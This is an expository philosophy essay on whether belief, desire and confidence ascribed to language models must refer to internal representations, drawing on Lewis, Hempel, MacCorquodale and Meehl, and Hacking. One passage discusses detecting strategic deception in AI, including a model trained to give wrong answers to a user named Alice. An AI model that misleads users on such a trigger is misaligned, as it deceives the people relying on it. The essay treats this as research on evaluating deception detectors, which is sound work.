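# Whether mental-state terms applied to AI systems must refer to internal representations

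## The question and the ideas it needs

People who use language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, describe them in the words they use for one another. A programmer says that the model believes the configuration file is in the main folder. A teacher says that it knows Canberra is the capital of Australia. Someone who has watched it repair a program says that it wants to make the tests pass. Each of these is an ascription, a statement that a system has a certain mental state. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about what makes an ascription true, and in particular about whether the system must contain something that represents what it believes, knows or wants.

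The programmer's statement may be true because some state inside the model represents the file's location and leads the model to open the main folder and not another. Or it may be true simply because the model consistently acts as something with that belief would: it opens the folder, writes commands that presuppose the file is there, and corrects a user who says otherwise. The goal could likewise be an inner state that represents passing the tests as the target, or only a steady tendency to do whatever gets the tests to pass, including trying another method when the first fails. Knowledge adds a complication, because nobody can know a falsehood. The teacher's statement is true only if Canberra is the capital, so on any view its truth depends partly on something outside the model.

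### Three questions that run together

One can ask what a word such as "believes" means or refers to, what makes an ascription true, and what counts as evidence for it. Keeling and Street (2024) separate these questions for credence, a degree of confidence in a proposition, in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*. Suppose researchers ask a model a hundred times who directed *Fight Club*, get "David Fincher" 95 times, and report that the model is about 95% confident that Fincher directed it.

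Keeling and Street argue against two readings of researchers' reports of a model's confidence. The first treats such a report as shorthand for a claim about which words the model is likely to produce next. They reject this because researchers ascribe to models confidence in all sorts of propositions, few of which are about which word follows which. The second treats the report as describing a useful signal, tuned so that 80% of the answers marked "80%" are right, with no suggestion that the signal reflects any confidence the model has. Keeling and Street answer the second by citing the researchers' stated aims. Researchers want models to be honest about their confidence, and they warn that a model could produce well-tuned numbers merely by imitating a person whose numbers are well tuned. That warning would be pointless if researchers meant only the numbers.

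So the researchers generally mean it literally. The second question is whether language models have credences at all. Keeling and Street find it plausible that they do, but consider the evidence inconclusive. They are more sceptical on the third question. Even if models have credences, the usual techniques may not track them, in which case the published figures would be generally false.

Confusing the second and third questions causes the most trouble. Everyone agrees that behaviour is evidence about belief. On some theories, believing is nothing more than behaving in the right way across enough actual and possible situations. But someone who argues "we can only find out what it believes by watching what it does, so its belief is just what it does" has moved from the third question to the second without an argument. It is also a mistake to move from the first question to the second by arguing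 that "belief" means an inner state and that the model must therefore have one.

### Attitudes, representations, vehicles and contents

Belief and desire are what philosophers call propositional attitudes, mental states directed at something that can be true or false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) notes that people can take different attitudes to the same proposition, as when one person fears what another hopes for. An ascription therefore has two parts, an attitude and a proposition, and Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, shows why both matter for AI. A system that represents "kill humans" and one that represents "don't kill humans" may both have the concepts *kill* and *humans* active. And a system that believes an earthquake has happened is in a very different state from one that has an earthquake as its goal. An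 inner state that corresponded to an ascription would have to determine both the attitude and the proposition, so finding that a model has the concept of an earthquake shows little about what it believes or desires.

AI researchers often use "representation" for any pattern of activity inside a network. Chalmers uses the word more narrowly, for internal entities that stand for something else, as the symbol "2" stands for the number two. The dispute about belief needs this narrower sense plus a causal condition. An internal representation is then a state inside a system that stands for something and affects what the system does because it stands for that thing. Something inside a language model causes its output, and the question is whether that cause represents anything and, if so, whether it represents the right thing.

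A representation has a vehicle, which is the physical or computational state that does the representing, and a content, which is what that state represents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of certain marine bacteria that contain tiny magnets, which line up with the Earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere magnetic north tends downward, so bacteria that swim along the line of their magnets reach deep water, away from the oxygen-rich surface water that is toxic to them. The vehicle is the orientation of the magnets, and the content is roughly that safe water lies in that direction. If someone held a strong magnet above the water, the bacteria's magnets would turn but the safe water would not move, so the content would be false.

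This example illustrates the philosopher Fred Dretske's theory of representation, but Dretske did not think that the bacteria believe anything. He thought belief requires an integrated set of representational systems, acquired in part through learning and ready to guide behaviour. So it is more or less agreed that something can have representations without having beliefs, and the dispute is over whether it can have beliefs without representations.

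Some writers settle the question by definition. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026), for example, defines a belief as a representation of how the world is, and a desire as either a representation of how the world is to be made or a ranking of the possibilities. It can then treat whether AI systems have beliefs or desires as a largely empirical question. This definition has a long tradition and gives researchers something to look for, but it assumes that mental-state terms refer to internal representations, which several of the theories below deny.

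### How a language model works

A language model is a neural network that takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A program then picks one token at random, weighted by those probabilities, adds it to the text, and feeds the longer text back in. Repeating this produces a reply.

A language model computes with two sets of numbers, called weights and activations. The weights, of which a large model has hundreds of billions, determine how the network turns a text into probabilities. During training, an algorithm compares the model's predictions with real text and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. A second phase of training makes the model more likely to give replies that human or AI raters prefer. The weights then normally stay fixed while people use the model. The activations are the numbers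 the network computes while it processes a particular text. Each token enters as a list of numbers, and each layer revises that list, taking the earlier tokens into account.

People believe that Paris is the capital of France even when they are asleep, and they may also actively judge it to be true at a given moment. Chalmers suggests that in a neural network, the weights would encode the standing belief and the activations would encode the active judgment.

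Researchers study what information a model's activations carry by training probes, small classifiers that read off some property of the input from the activations alone. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, describe a well-known case. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a model on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without telling it the rules or showing it a board. They then trained probes to guess from the model's activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or blank, and the probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time. This kind of success shows that the activations carry information about the board, but not that the model uses it. Chalmers notes that correlations are easy to find. A stronger test is to change the activations and see whether the model's moves change accordingly.

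### The main answers

Representationalists such as Dretske and Jerry Fodor hold that believing the file is in the main folder means having an internal representation with that content that plays the causal role of a belief, so that the system can use it in reasoning and in deciding what to do. On this view, a system without such a representation does not have the belief, even if it behaves as if it does.

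Interpretationists, most famously Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, hold that a system has the beliefs and desires that best make sense of its behaviour. For them, its inner workings matter only because they produce behaviour that an observer can interpret this way.

Dispositionalists hold that to believe something is to be disposed to act and react as someone who believes it would. In Schwitzgebel's example (*Dispositionalism vs. Representationalism*, 2022), someone who believes there is beer in the fridge is disposed to go there when they want a beer and to be surprised if they find none.

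Instrumentalists hold that using a word such as "believes" is justified if it helps people predict behavior, and that the word need not name anything real. The strictest version holds that there are no beliefs at all and that talk of them is a convenient tool.

Eliminativists, such as Paul Churchland, agree that there are no beliefs but want to drop the vocabulary from science. They regard "belief" as a term from a mistaken theory of the mind, comparable to "phlogiston", the substance chemists once thought burning things gave off.

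Representationalism is probably the most widely held of these views, according to *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective* (2022), in which Eric Schwitzgebel nonetheless argues for dispositionalism. Its popularity does not decide much, because philosophers formed these views with humans and animals in mind. Humans generally have both the inner states and the patterns of behaviour, so the theories rarely disagree about who believes what, but a language model might have one without the other.

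Interpretationism is easily confused with instrumentalism because neither requires an inner representation, but they differ over whether belief attributions can be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares beliefs, as Dennett sees them, to the equator. No red stripe runs through the Congo, yet it is true that the equator crosses the Congo and false that it crosses Norway. An interpretationist can likewise say it is true that the model believes the file is in the main folder and false that it believes the file is in the backup folder, because only the first belief fits what the model does. "Believes" then works much like an intervening variable in science, a term that only summarises relations among observations. Statements using such a term are true as long as those relations hold.

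The encyclopedia classifies Dennett's view as "soft" instrumentalism because, on that view, beliefs are less robustly real than mountains. The label is slightly unfortunate, because Dennett commits himself to more than an instrumentalist needs to. He accepts that a sufficiently sophisticated chess machine would have beliefs, whereas a strict instrumentalist need only recommend talking as though it did.

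Researchers can also use the interpretationist's test without accepting the theory. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers describes such models as having quasi-beliefs. A system has a quasi-belief if its behaviour can be interpreted as believing, whether or not it really believes. Two researchers who disagree about the issues in the last few paragraphs could still agree that the model quasi-believes the file is in the main folder, and use that to predict which folder it will open.

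### Consciousness and lying

These questions seem separate from the question of consciousness. Chalmers remarks that a thermostat plausibly represents the temperature as being 60 degrees and has 70 degrees as its goal, and one can say this without deciding whether it feels like anything to be a thermostat. He considers consciousness the harder problem because he sees a much wider gap between computation and experience than between computation and belief. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), a technical paper about getting AI systems to report what they know, ascribes beliefs and knowledge to them but takes no position on "mind" or "consciousness". The questions are not completely separate, though. Schwitzgebel counts the disposition to *feel* surprise among those that make up a belief, so on his account a system that felt nothing would lack part of what believers typically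 have. Anyone who thinks that belief requires consciousness will have to settle the question of consciousness first.

The dispute affects at least one practical task, which is detecting deception by AI systems. On a common definition, to lie is to state what one believes to be false, so judging whether a model has lied requires some view of what it believes. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) face this problem in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, where they consider how to test methods for flagging deception. They define strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone else in order to bring about some outcome, and they argue that distinguishing it from simpler behaviour requires claims about the model's internal beliefs and goals. One of their examples is a model trained to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice. The model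 misinforms Alice, but it may only be executing a trained response, without aiming to make her believe anything.

Contradictions are no easier to classify. Suppose a model tells one user that a file is in the main folder and tells another that it is in the backup folder. The model seems to have lied to one of them, but Smith and colleagues find that a prompt can sometimes appear to change what a model believes, in which case both answers might be honest. Whether the model lied depends on what it believed when it gave each answer. A representationalist would look for a state in the activations that represents the file's location, and an interpretationist would look at whether the rest of what the model says and does in that conversation fits the answer it gave. If the two methods pointed to different folders, the representationalist and the interpretationist would disagree about whether the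 same answer was a lie.

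## Theoretical terms that summarise data and terms that name something

In the 1930s and 1940s, psychologists explained how rats learn by ascribing drives, expectancies and "habit strength" to them. These words raise the same problem as "believes". Nobody could see any of these things, and the psychologists disagreed about whether the words stood for anything inside the rat. MacCorquodale and Meehl (1948) thought the dispute was confused because people treated all such words alike. They kept the term "intervening variable" for words that only summarise observations, and used "hypothetical construct" for words meant to name some further entity or process.

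### Resistance and the electron

Electrical resistance is an example of a term that only summarises data. If a wire has a resistance of 10 ohms, 10 volts will drive 1 ampere through it, 20 volts will drive 2 amperes, and so on. Someone who has established these relations doesn't need to check anything else before saying that the resistance is 10 ohms. The term "electron", by contrast, is supposed to name a thing. Physicists support claims about electrons with observations, but those observations could all turn out as predicted even if there were no electrons.

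The philosopher Hans Reichenbach had already made a similar distinction between inferred things, which he called *illata*, and *abstracta*, the term Dennett later applied to beliefs. Reichenbach's examples of illata include molecules and other people's minds.

MacCorquodale and Meehl give three criteria for telling the two kinds of term apart and illustrate the criteria with the theory of gases. At a constant temperature, the pressure of a gas multiplied by its volume stays the same ($PV = K$). The kinetic theory explains this with the hypothesis that a gas consists of small particles that bounce off the walls of the container.

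One way to tell the two kinds of term apart is by their vocabulary. A definition of resistance needs only volts and amperes, but nobody can reduce "particle" to readings of pressure and volume. MacCorquodale and Meehl make an exception for noncommittal words such as "state". B. F. Skinner defined emotion as a state of the organism, but they count it as an intervening variable because he described this state only by what produces it and how it changes the animal's responses. By the same standard, someone who calls a language model's belief an "internal state" has not yet claimed that anything in particular is inside the model.

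Another difference is whether the observed laws are enough to guarantee the truth of statements that use the term. A statement about resistance is true if voltage and current are related in the right way. The kinetic theory also requires an observed law, $PV = K$, to be true, but the theory could be false even if that law holds. A physicist can derive the gas law from the kinetic theory, but not the reverse.

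The remaining mark applies to quantities. Resistance is voltage divided by current, so one can get it by rearranging terms already in the law, but no rearrangement of $PV = K$ gives the mass or speed of a particle. MacCorquodale and Meehl were less sure of this mark than of the other two, though they could not think of any exceptions.

Physicists explain electrical resistance by what happens to electrons as they move through a metal. But people measured resistance long before anyone had heard of electrons, and discovering the mechanism did not change what makes it true that a wire has a resistance of 10 ohms. Similarly, if researchers found the mechanism that makes a language model behave like a believer, that alone would not show that "belief" had named it.

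### Hull's habit strength

The psychologist Clark Hull published an equation in 1943 for how strongly an animal has acquired a habit, such as pressing a bar for food. MacCorquodale and Meehl use it to show how easily a summary can look like a discovery about the inside of a rat. With $H$ for habit strength, the equation is:

$$H = M\,(1-e^{-kw})\;e^{-jt}\;e^{-ut'}\;(1-e^{-iN})$$

An experimenter can measure four of these quantities directly: the amount of the reward ($w$), the delay before the animal gets it ($t$), the time between the signal and the response ($t'$), and the number of times the animal has been rewarded ($N$). The other letters on the right are constants. The two factors in brackets rise towards 1 as rewards get larger or more numerous, and the other two factors shrink as $t$ and $t'$ increase. If hunger and similar conditions stay the same, the measured strength of the response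 is proportional to $H$.

MacCorquodale and Meehl call the last factor "cumulative reinforcement" and imagine a critic who asks whether it really exists. The term is defined only by its place in the equation, so the critic can only be asking whether the response depends on the measured quantities as the equation specifies. Experiments can settle that, and it would make no sense to accept their results and still reject the variable.

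The data also do not favour any particular way of grouping the factors. Suppose that $M$ is 100 and that on some trial the four factors come to 0.8, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.5. Hull multiplies $M$ by all four factors and gets a habit strength of 18. Another psychologist could multiply $M$ by the first three, call the result (36) "learning capacity", and then multiply it by the last factor, a cumulative reinforcement of 0.5. Someone else could set aside the factor for $t'$ instead. All of them would predict the same response on every trial. MacCorquodale and Meehl count 15 equivalent sets of variables, which is the number of ways of sorting four factors into groups, and say that only convenience can decide among them.

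If habit strength is supposed to be a condition of the rat's nervous system, the groupings are no longer equivalent, because some may correspond to real conditions and others may not. Habit strength then has what MacCorquodale and Meehl, following Reichenbach, call surplus meaning, and Hull's theory could be false even if his equation fitted every trial.

A word can acquire surplus meaning without anyone announcing it. MacCorquodale and Meehl's example is "libido". Psychoanalysts introduced it as a general name for sexual needs, then explained symptoms by saying that libido flows, gets dammed up and turns into anxiety. Those explanations require something in the nervous system that behaves like a fluid. MacCorquodale and Meehl doubted that there is any such thing, though they allowed that some undiscovered process might have the right formal properties.

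The change can also be legitimate. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) describe how the notion of temperature began with how hot things feel. People found that the height of a column of mercury roughly agreed with touch and gave more regular results, for instance when they measured melting points. Kinetic theory eventually explained why mercury expands when heated. By then scientists trusted the thermometer over touch, which they had first used to check it. Cronbach and Meehl also warn against reading the 1948 paper as being about physiology. A psychologist can posit a trait such as latent hostility without identifying it with anything in the brain. Similarly, a researcher can claim that a language model has an inner state without specifying which activations make it up.

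### Whether science needs theoretical terms

MacCorquodale and Meehl thought that it is "the business of a hypothetical construct to be 'true'". Instrumentalists about science disagree. Pierre Duhem, a French physicist and philosopher, argued in 1906 that a physical theory is a system of mathematical statements that represents experimental laws as simply, completely and exactly as possible, and that it does not explain anything. He thought that explaining would mean uncovering the reality behind appearances, and that physicists who claimed to do this would get drawn into the endless disputes of metaphysicians.

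Some instrumentalists go further and deny that theoretical terms refer to anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theoretical Terms in Science* (2013) describes a formalist version, on which a theory is a set of symbols with rules for manipulating them, and only the observational symbols stand for anything in the world. "There are electrons" is then a step in a calculation from one set of instrument readings to another. This is more radical than saying electrons are like resistance, because a statement about a wire's resistance is true or false.

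Bas van Fraassen, who set out constructive empiricism in 1980, is also cautious about electrons, but for a different reason. He takes theories literally, so a theory that posits electrons is false if there are none. But he thinks a scientist can accept the theory without believing that electrons exist, because accepting a theory only requires believing that it is right about what people can observe. Someone could likewise agree that "the model believes the bridge is open" is a claim that a language model contains a representation, use the statement to predict what the model will do, and remain agnostic about whether the representation exists.

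If only the observations matter, it is natural to wonder why scientists bother with theoretical terms. Hempel (1958), in *The Theoretician's Dilemma*, puts this as an argument:

1. The terms of a theory either serve their purpose or they do not.
2. If they do not, they are unnecessary.
3. If they do, they establish connections among observable events. But then a law could connect those events directly, so the terms are again unnecessary.
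4. Therefore the terms of any theory are unnecessary.

The argument depends mainly on the third premise. Skinner had defended a similar premise for psychology. He argued that if an observable event determines a hidden state, and the hidden state determines a response, then the response depends lawfully on the event, and a psychologist may as well study that dependence. Hempel gives a simple example from physics. "Wood floats on water and iron sinks" has exceptions, since some wood sinks and a hollow iron ball can float. A better law is that a solid floats on a liquid if its specific gravity is lower than the liquid's. But specific gravity is just weight divided by volume, so one can state this law using only weights and volumes.

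Most theoretical terms have no such definition, but a theorem that the logician William Craig published in 1953 seems to show that scientists could do without them too. Suppose a theory allows a physicist to infer observation B from observation A. Then the theory implies the sentence "if A, then B", which contains no theoretical terms. The collection of all the purely observational sentences that the theory implies therefore supports the same deductions from one observation to another. Craig proved that, under very mild conditions, one can turn this collection into a theory with its own axioms. His method lists the observational sentences, removes many of the duplicates, and makes each remaining sentence an axiom.

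Hempel accepts the theorem but rejects the third premise, because scientists want a theory to be economical and to suggest new hypotheses, as well as to let them deduce one observation from another. Craig's method always produces infinitely many axioms, even where a few would have been enough, and Craig himself wrote that they "fail to simplify or to provide genuine insight".

Hempel also argues that the rewritten theory can lose predictions. He imagines a tiny theory on which white phosphorus smells of garlic, dissolves in turpentine, in vegetable oils and in ether, and burns the skin. White phosphorus also has an ignition temperature of 30°C, and anything with that ignition temperature bursts into flame in air warmer than 30°C. The theory gives no set of observations that guarantees that something is white phosphorus, so no observation strictly implies any other, and Craig's method leaves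 only logical truths. But a chemist who finds a lump with all five observable properties can infer that the theoretical term "white phosphorus" probably applies to it, and from that predict that it will catch fire in air warmer than 30°C.

Philosophers argued about this and similar examples for years. The thesis *Craig's Theorem and Scientific Instrumentalism* rejects the argument that a theory rewritten by Craig's method loses inductive power. But it concludes that the theorem does not support instrumentalism, because the rewritten theory can explain less than the original on each of the ten accounts of explanation the thesis considers. Lutz reports in *On Hempel on Hempel* that Hempel later called the picture of theories in his essay "misleading", though "not strictly untenable".

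Even if Hempel's reply succeeds, it shows only that scientists need theoretical terms, and an instrumentalist can accept that these terms are indispensable tools. The phosphorus example is a bigger problem for instrumentalists who say that theoretical statements are neither true nor false. The chemist's reasoning includes the step "this is probably white phosphorus", and it is hard to see how a statement that cannot be true could be probably true.

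Hempel also objects to using reference to separate intervening variables from hypothetical constructs. He argues that saying a theory's terms refer to things that exist is just saying that the theory is true. More exactly, he expresses the claim that these things exist with a Ramsey sentence, which replaces each theoretical term with "there is something that". If Hull's theory is true, then habit strength exists, even if it is only shorthand for a product of four factors. I think this is right, but it doesn't affect MacCorquodale and Meehl's second mark.

 

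Asking whether "believes" refers to something is therefore less useful than asking whether it could be false to say that a system believes something even though it behaves, and would behave in other circumstances, exactly as a believer would.

### Hacking's criterion

Ian Hacking thought that philosophers had paid too much attention to theories and too little to experiments. In *Experimentation and scientific realism*, a chapter of his 1983 book *Representing and Intervening*, he argues that experimental work gives the strongest evidence that unobservable things are real, because physicists regularly manipulate them to investigate something else.

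A friend's search for free quarks convinced Hacking that electrons are real. The experimenters suspended a tiny ball of niobium in a magnetic field and gradually changed its electric charge. If the charge passed from negative to positive at a third of an electron's charge rather than at zero, there had to be a loose quark on the ball. When Hacking asked how they changed the charge, his friend said they sprayed the ball with positrons or electrons. Hacking concluded that "if you can spray them then they are real". The experimenters were using electrons as tools to look for quarks, which were still hypothetical.

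One objection is that people can manipulate something successfully while being wrong about what it is. Eighteenth-century chemists heated metal ores with charcoal because they thought phlogiston would pass from the charcoal into the ore and turn it into metal. They reliably got metal, but phlogiston does not exist, and the charcoal works by removing oxygen from the ore. In *Extracting Ontological Commitments From Experimental Practice*, Ruyant thinks that Hacking's view is viable only with a more modest, pragmatic notion of existence.

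Hacking's criterion also does not match MacCorquodale and Meehl's distinction. An electrician can increase the resistance of a circuit to dim a lamp, so resistance seems to pass the test as well as electrons do. Similarly, a researcher who changes a language model's activations and thereby changes its answers has shown that those activations affect the answers, but would need further evidence to show that they amount to a belief.

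### "This model is 70% confident"

Suppose a researcher asks a language model 100 times whether a certain bridge is open, gets 70 yes answers, and reports that the model is 70% confident that the bridge is open. If confidence is an intervening variable, the report may mean only that the model answers yes 70% of the time, in which case the count is enough to make it true. If confidence is a hypothetical construct, the report means that some state inside the model represents the bridge as open, with a strength of about 70%, and causes the model to answer yes that often. This could be false even if the count is right. For example, the model might answer yes to 70% of all questions phrased this way, whatever they are about.

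The program that picks each token has a setting that makes it favour the most likely tokens more strongly. Turning this setting up could raise the share of yeses from 70% to 95% without changing how the network processes the question. The model would then have become more confident if confidence is just the share of yeses, but not if confidence is an inner state that the network is in before the program picks a token.

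The researcher could make the summary less crude by counting the yeses, asking the model to state its confidence as a number, and seeing what odds it accepts on a bet. MacCorquodale and Meehl discuss a similar case in physics, where an electric current can be measured by how much silver it deposits or how far it deflects a needle. The two methods agree because of how the world is, not by definition. If the three measures of the model's confidence came to 70%, 95% and 50%, there would be no single quantity for "the model's confidence" to summarise, and little reason to posit a single inner state behind them. If all three came to 70% across many questions, that would be some evidence of a common cause, but on the summary reading, the term describes just that agreement. Statistical methods that estimate one hidden quantity from several measures do not remove this ambiguity.

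To tell the readings apart, researchers would have to look inside the model. Suppose the three measures always agree, but each depends on a different part of the network, so that changing the activations behind the stated number leaves the answers and the bets unchanged. The summary would still be true of the model as it normally runs, but the claim that one inner state produces all three results would be false. If instead changing one set of activations moved all three measures from 70% to 40%, and left the model's confidence about other things unchanged, the claim would have passed a test it could have failed. MacCorquodale and Meehl point out that Skinner hypothesised nothing about what goes on inside an animal, so no discovery about its nervous system could have refuted him. But discoveries about a model's internals could refute researchers who mean their reports of confidence literally,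 as Keeling and Street think researchers generally do.

Someone who prefers the summary reading could reply by widening the summary to include what the model does when researchers change its activations. The two readings would then differ much less, because the report would be false in many of the same cases as the claim about an inner state. So whether "confidence" is an intervening variable depends on which observations it summarises, and researchers need to specify these before they run the experiment.

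## Defining belief and desire by their causal role

A researcher who says that a model is 70% confident can mean that something inside the model makes this true without knowing what it is. The philosopher David Lewis explained how a term can have this kind of meaning. In *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications* (1972), he defines a mental state as whatever state has certain causes and effects, including stimuli, behaviour and other mental states. This is a form of functionalism, the view that a state counts as a belief or a pain because of the role it plays, not because of what it is made of.

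Unlike Skinner's definition of emotion, Lewis's definition requires that something occupy the causal role. A system can therefore behave correctly and still lack the mental state ascribed to it, if nothing inside it has the right causes and effects.

Belief and desire have to be defined together, because the effect of a belief on behavior depends on the person's desires, and vice versa. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) gives the example of Gene, who believes that it is going to rain but leaves his umbrella at home because he enjoys singing in the rain. In the 1920s, Frank Ramsey, a British philosopher and mathematician, found a way to define such interdependent terms without circularity.

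### From a theory to a definition

Lewis introduces Ramsey's method with a detective story. A detective tells the guests at a country house that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr Body, that Y set a time bomb in the attic at 11:17, that X then gave Z a lead pipe in the billiard room, and so on. The guests have never heard these names before and learn what they mean only from the story. The detective could have explained the murder equally well by beginning "There are three people such that" and telling the same story about the first, the second and the third.

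In general, a theory contains some new terms, $t_1,\dots,t_n$, and some terms that people already understood, $o_1,\dots,o_m$. One can write the whole theory as a single long sentence:

$$T(t_1,\dots,t_n,\;o_1,\dots,o_m)$$

The next step is to replace each new term, wherever it occurs, with a variable. This leaves a formula that is neither true nor false, because the variables do not stand for anything in particular. Putting "there exist" in front turns it back into a sentence, the Ramsey sentence of the theory:

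$$\exists x_1\dots\exists x_n\;T(x_1,\dots,x_n,\;o_1,\dots,o_m)$$

A theory and its Ramsey sentence imply the same statements in the old vocabulary, so they are equally useful for prediction. Unlike a theory rewritten by Craig's method, a Ramsey sentence is as compact as the original theory, and it is false if nothing fills the roles.

The new terms no longer occur in the Ramsey sentence, so it cannot define them. Lewis (1970), in *How to Define Theoretical Terms*, adds a further step. He defines the terms as naming the things of which the theory is true, provided that it is true of only one set of things:

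$$\langle t_1,\dots,t_n\rangle = \text{the only } \langle x_1,\dots,x_n\rangle \text{ such that } T(x_1,\dots,x_n,\;o_1,\dots,o_m)$$

If the guests learn that the detective's story is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard, in that order, and of nobody else, they must conclude that X is Plum, Y is Peacock and Z is Mustard. If the story is true of nobody, "X" is like "the moon of Venus", which has a meaning but names nothing. If it is true of two different trios, "X" again names nothing, just as "the moon of Mars" names nothing because Mars has two moons. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap, whose proposal Lewis was revising, would have let the names refer to one of the trios without specifying which. Lewis suggests testing whether people who learn that a theory is true of two sets of things still call it true. If they do, Carnap is right about what theoretical terms mean.

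The detective might also have made a small mistake. Suppose he got everything right except that Y set the bomb twenty minutes later than he said. Strictly speaking, nobody then fits his story, but it would be silly to conclude that "Y" names nobody. So Lewis lets the terms name the things that come nearest to fitting the theory, as long as they come near enough and no other set of things comes equally near. He offers no measure of nearness and calls the notion hard to analyse but easy to understand.

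Lewis uses common-sense psychology as the theory that defines mental-state terms. He proposes collecting the platitudes about how stimuli, mental states and behaviour cause one another, keeping only those that everyone knows and knows that everyone else knows. Most of these platitudes, but not all, have to be true. Lewis calls the story that someone invented this theory a myth, but his working hypothesis is that mental-state terms mean what they would mean if the story were true.

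On this definition, if belief is whatever occupies role $R$, and research shows that neural state $N$ occupies role $R$, then belief is $N$. Likewise, researchers who found the occupant of the belief role in a language model would have discovered what "belief" names there. Belief would differ in this way from electrical resistance, where such research finds only the mechanism behind the property.

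### A robot that recharges itself

Suppose several warehouse robots share a charging dock. Its lamp is green when the dock is free and red when a robot is using it. Each robot sees the lamp only as it passes, so it has to keep track of what it saw last. Its battery sends one signal when it runs low and another when it is full. Someone watching might say that a robot drives to the dock when it wants to charge and believes the dock is free.

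Let $b$ be the belief-like term and $d$ the desire-like term. The observer's theory has three parts:

1. Seeing a green lamp causes the robot to be in $b$, and seeing a red lamp causes it to stop being in $b$.
2. A low-battery signal causes the robot to be in $d$, and a full-battery signal causes it to stop being in $d$.
3. Being in $b$ and being in $d$ together cause the robot to drive to the dock, and nothing else does.

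To write the Ramsey sentence, let an arrow mean "causes", and let $+x$ and $-x$ mean that the robot enters or leaves state $x$:

$$\exists x\,\exists y\,[(\text{green}\to +x)\ \&\ (\text{red}\to -x)\ \&\ (\text{low}\to +y)\ \&\ (\text{full}\to -y)\ \&\ (x\text{ with }y,\text{ and only that}\to\text{drive})]$$

In words, the robot has two states. A green lamp puts it into the first and a red lamp takes it out. A low battery puts it into the second and a full battery takes it out. Being in both states at once, and nothing else, causes the robot to drive to the dock. This description still uses the word "causes" but no longer uses "believes" or "wants".

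One robot has two registers, which are memory cells that each hold a 0 or a 1. A green lamp sets the first register to 1, and a red lamp sets it to 0. A low battery sets the second register to 1, and a full battery sets it to 0. A circuit connected to both registers sends the robot to the dock when both hold a 1. This robot satisfies the Ramsey sentence, where $x$ is the first register's holding a 1 and $y$ is the second register's holding a 1. By Lewis's definition, $b$ names the first of these states.

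The other robot has a single memory cell, which can be at any of four voltages, A, B, C or D. It looks up what to do in this table:

| Voltage now | Green lamp | Red lamp | Low battery | Full battery | Drive to dock? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | go to B | stay | go to C | stay | no |
| B | stay | go to A | go to D | stay | no |
| C | go to D | stay | stay | go to A | no |
| D | stay | go to C | stay | go to B | yes |

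If both robots start with full batteries and have just seen a red lamp, they will behave alike whatever signals they both receive. Suppose each passes a green lamp at ten o'clock and its battery runs low at eleven. In the first robot, one register changes to 1 and then another does. The second robot's cell goes from A to B to D, and both robots drive to the dock.

The second robot satisfies the Ramsey sentence if the variables can stand for either-or states, such as being at B or D, but not if they can stand only for single voltages. Being at B or D has the right causes for $x$, because a green lamp always produces that state and a red lamp always ends it. Being at C or D has the right causes for $y$. The cell is in both either-or states only when it is at D, which is exactly when the robot drives to the dock. No single voltage can be $x$, because a green lamp moves the cell from A to B when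 the battery is full and from C to D when the battery is already low.

Some early functionalists, notably Hilary Putnam, identified mental states with the states in a table like this one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains why most functionalists now prefer Ramsey sentences: a state in such a table is the total state of the system at a time. Voltage D corresponds to believing that the dock is free and wanting to charge, and no single voltage corresponds to the belief alone. (Philosophers have also used vastly larger tables, which list a reply to every possible conversation, to argue that believing must involve more than behaving correctly.)

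Neither robot contains anything like a sentence, and the method does not require one. A register, a map or a pattern of activations could occupy a causal role equally well. The robot's Ramsey sentence does not specify what the state represents. It would be the same if the observer had introduced $b$ as "remembers that the lamp was green" instead of "believes that the dock is free". If the lamp got stuck on green while another robot was charging, the robot would have a false belief about the dock on one description and an accurate memory of the lamp on the other.

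The full common-sense theory covers beliefs in countless propositions. Lewis treats belief as one state that relates people to propositions, much as temperature relates objects to numbers. So whatever fills the whole role must be able to vary with what the system believes, and each variation must have appropriate causes and effects. Representationalists who want a further account of why a given variation represents that the dock is free, such as Dretske's account of the bacteria and their magnets, must add it to the definition.

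### Role and realiser

When the first robot believes that the dock is free, "belief" could refer to the realiser, which is the register's holding a 1, or to the more abstract property of having some state that plays the belief role. Functionalists disagree about which it is, and their usual example is pain. Suppose that activity in certain nerve fibres plays the role of pain in humans and a silicon state plays it in Martians. For Lewis, "pain" refers to the nerve activity in humans and the silicon state in Martians, just as "the head of state" refers to different people in different countries. Others identify pain with the role property, which humans and Martians share. In *Troubles with Functionalism*, Block reports their argument that creatures without brains can realise the same abstract machine as creatures with brains, so if pain is a functional state, it cannot be a brain state.

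If a set of activations in a language model played the belief role, Lewis would say that "belief" refers to those activations in the model and to a neural state in a person. On the other view, the word refers to the property of having something that plays the role, which the model and the person share. A system has that property only if something in it plays the role, so the ascription is true in the same circumstances on either view, and a researcher looking for what plays the role doesn't need to settle the dispute.

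### Common sense or scientific psychology

Which theory supplies the role matters much more. Lewis uses common sense, while psychofunctionalists use the best scientific theory of the mind, which may include facts that ordinary people have never heard of. Suppose engineers find that the first robot's register fades to 0 an hour after the robot sees a green lamp. If their theory makes this fading part of what it is to be in $b$, a robot that remembers for two hours is never in $b$. If they treat the fading as a detail of how one model of robot realises $b$, the two-hour robot can still be in $b$.

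In *AI Wellbeing* (2025), Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini apply both approaches to language agents, which are programs that combine a language model with files that record the system's observations, plans and goals in English. Their main example is a group of agents that Park and colleagues built in 2023 and placed in a simulated town called Smallville. One agent's description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The program repeatedly gave the language model this goal and relevant memories, and the model wrote plans for the agent to carry out. The agent went round the town, inviting every resident and asking what activities they would like.

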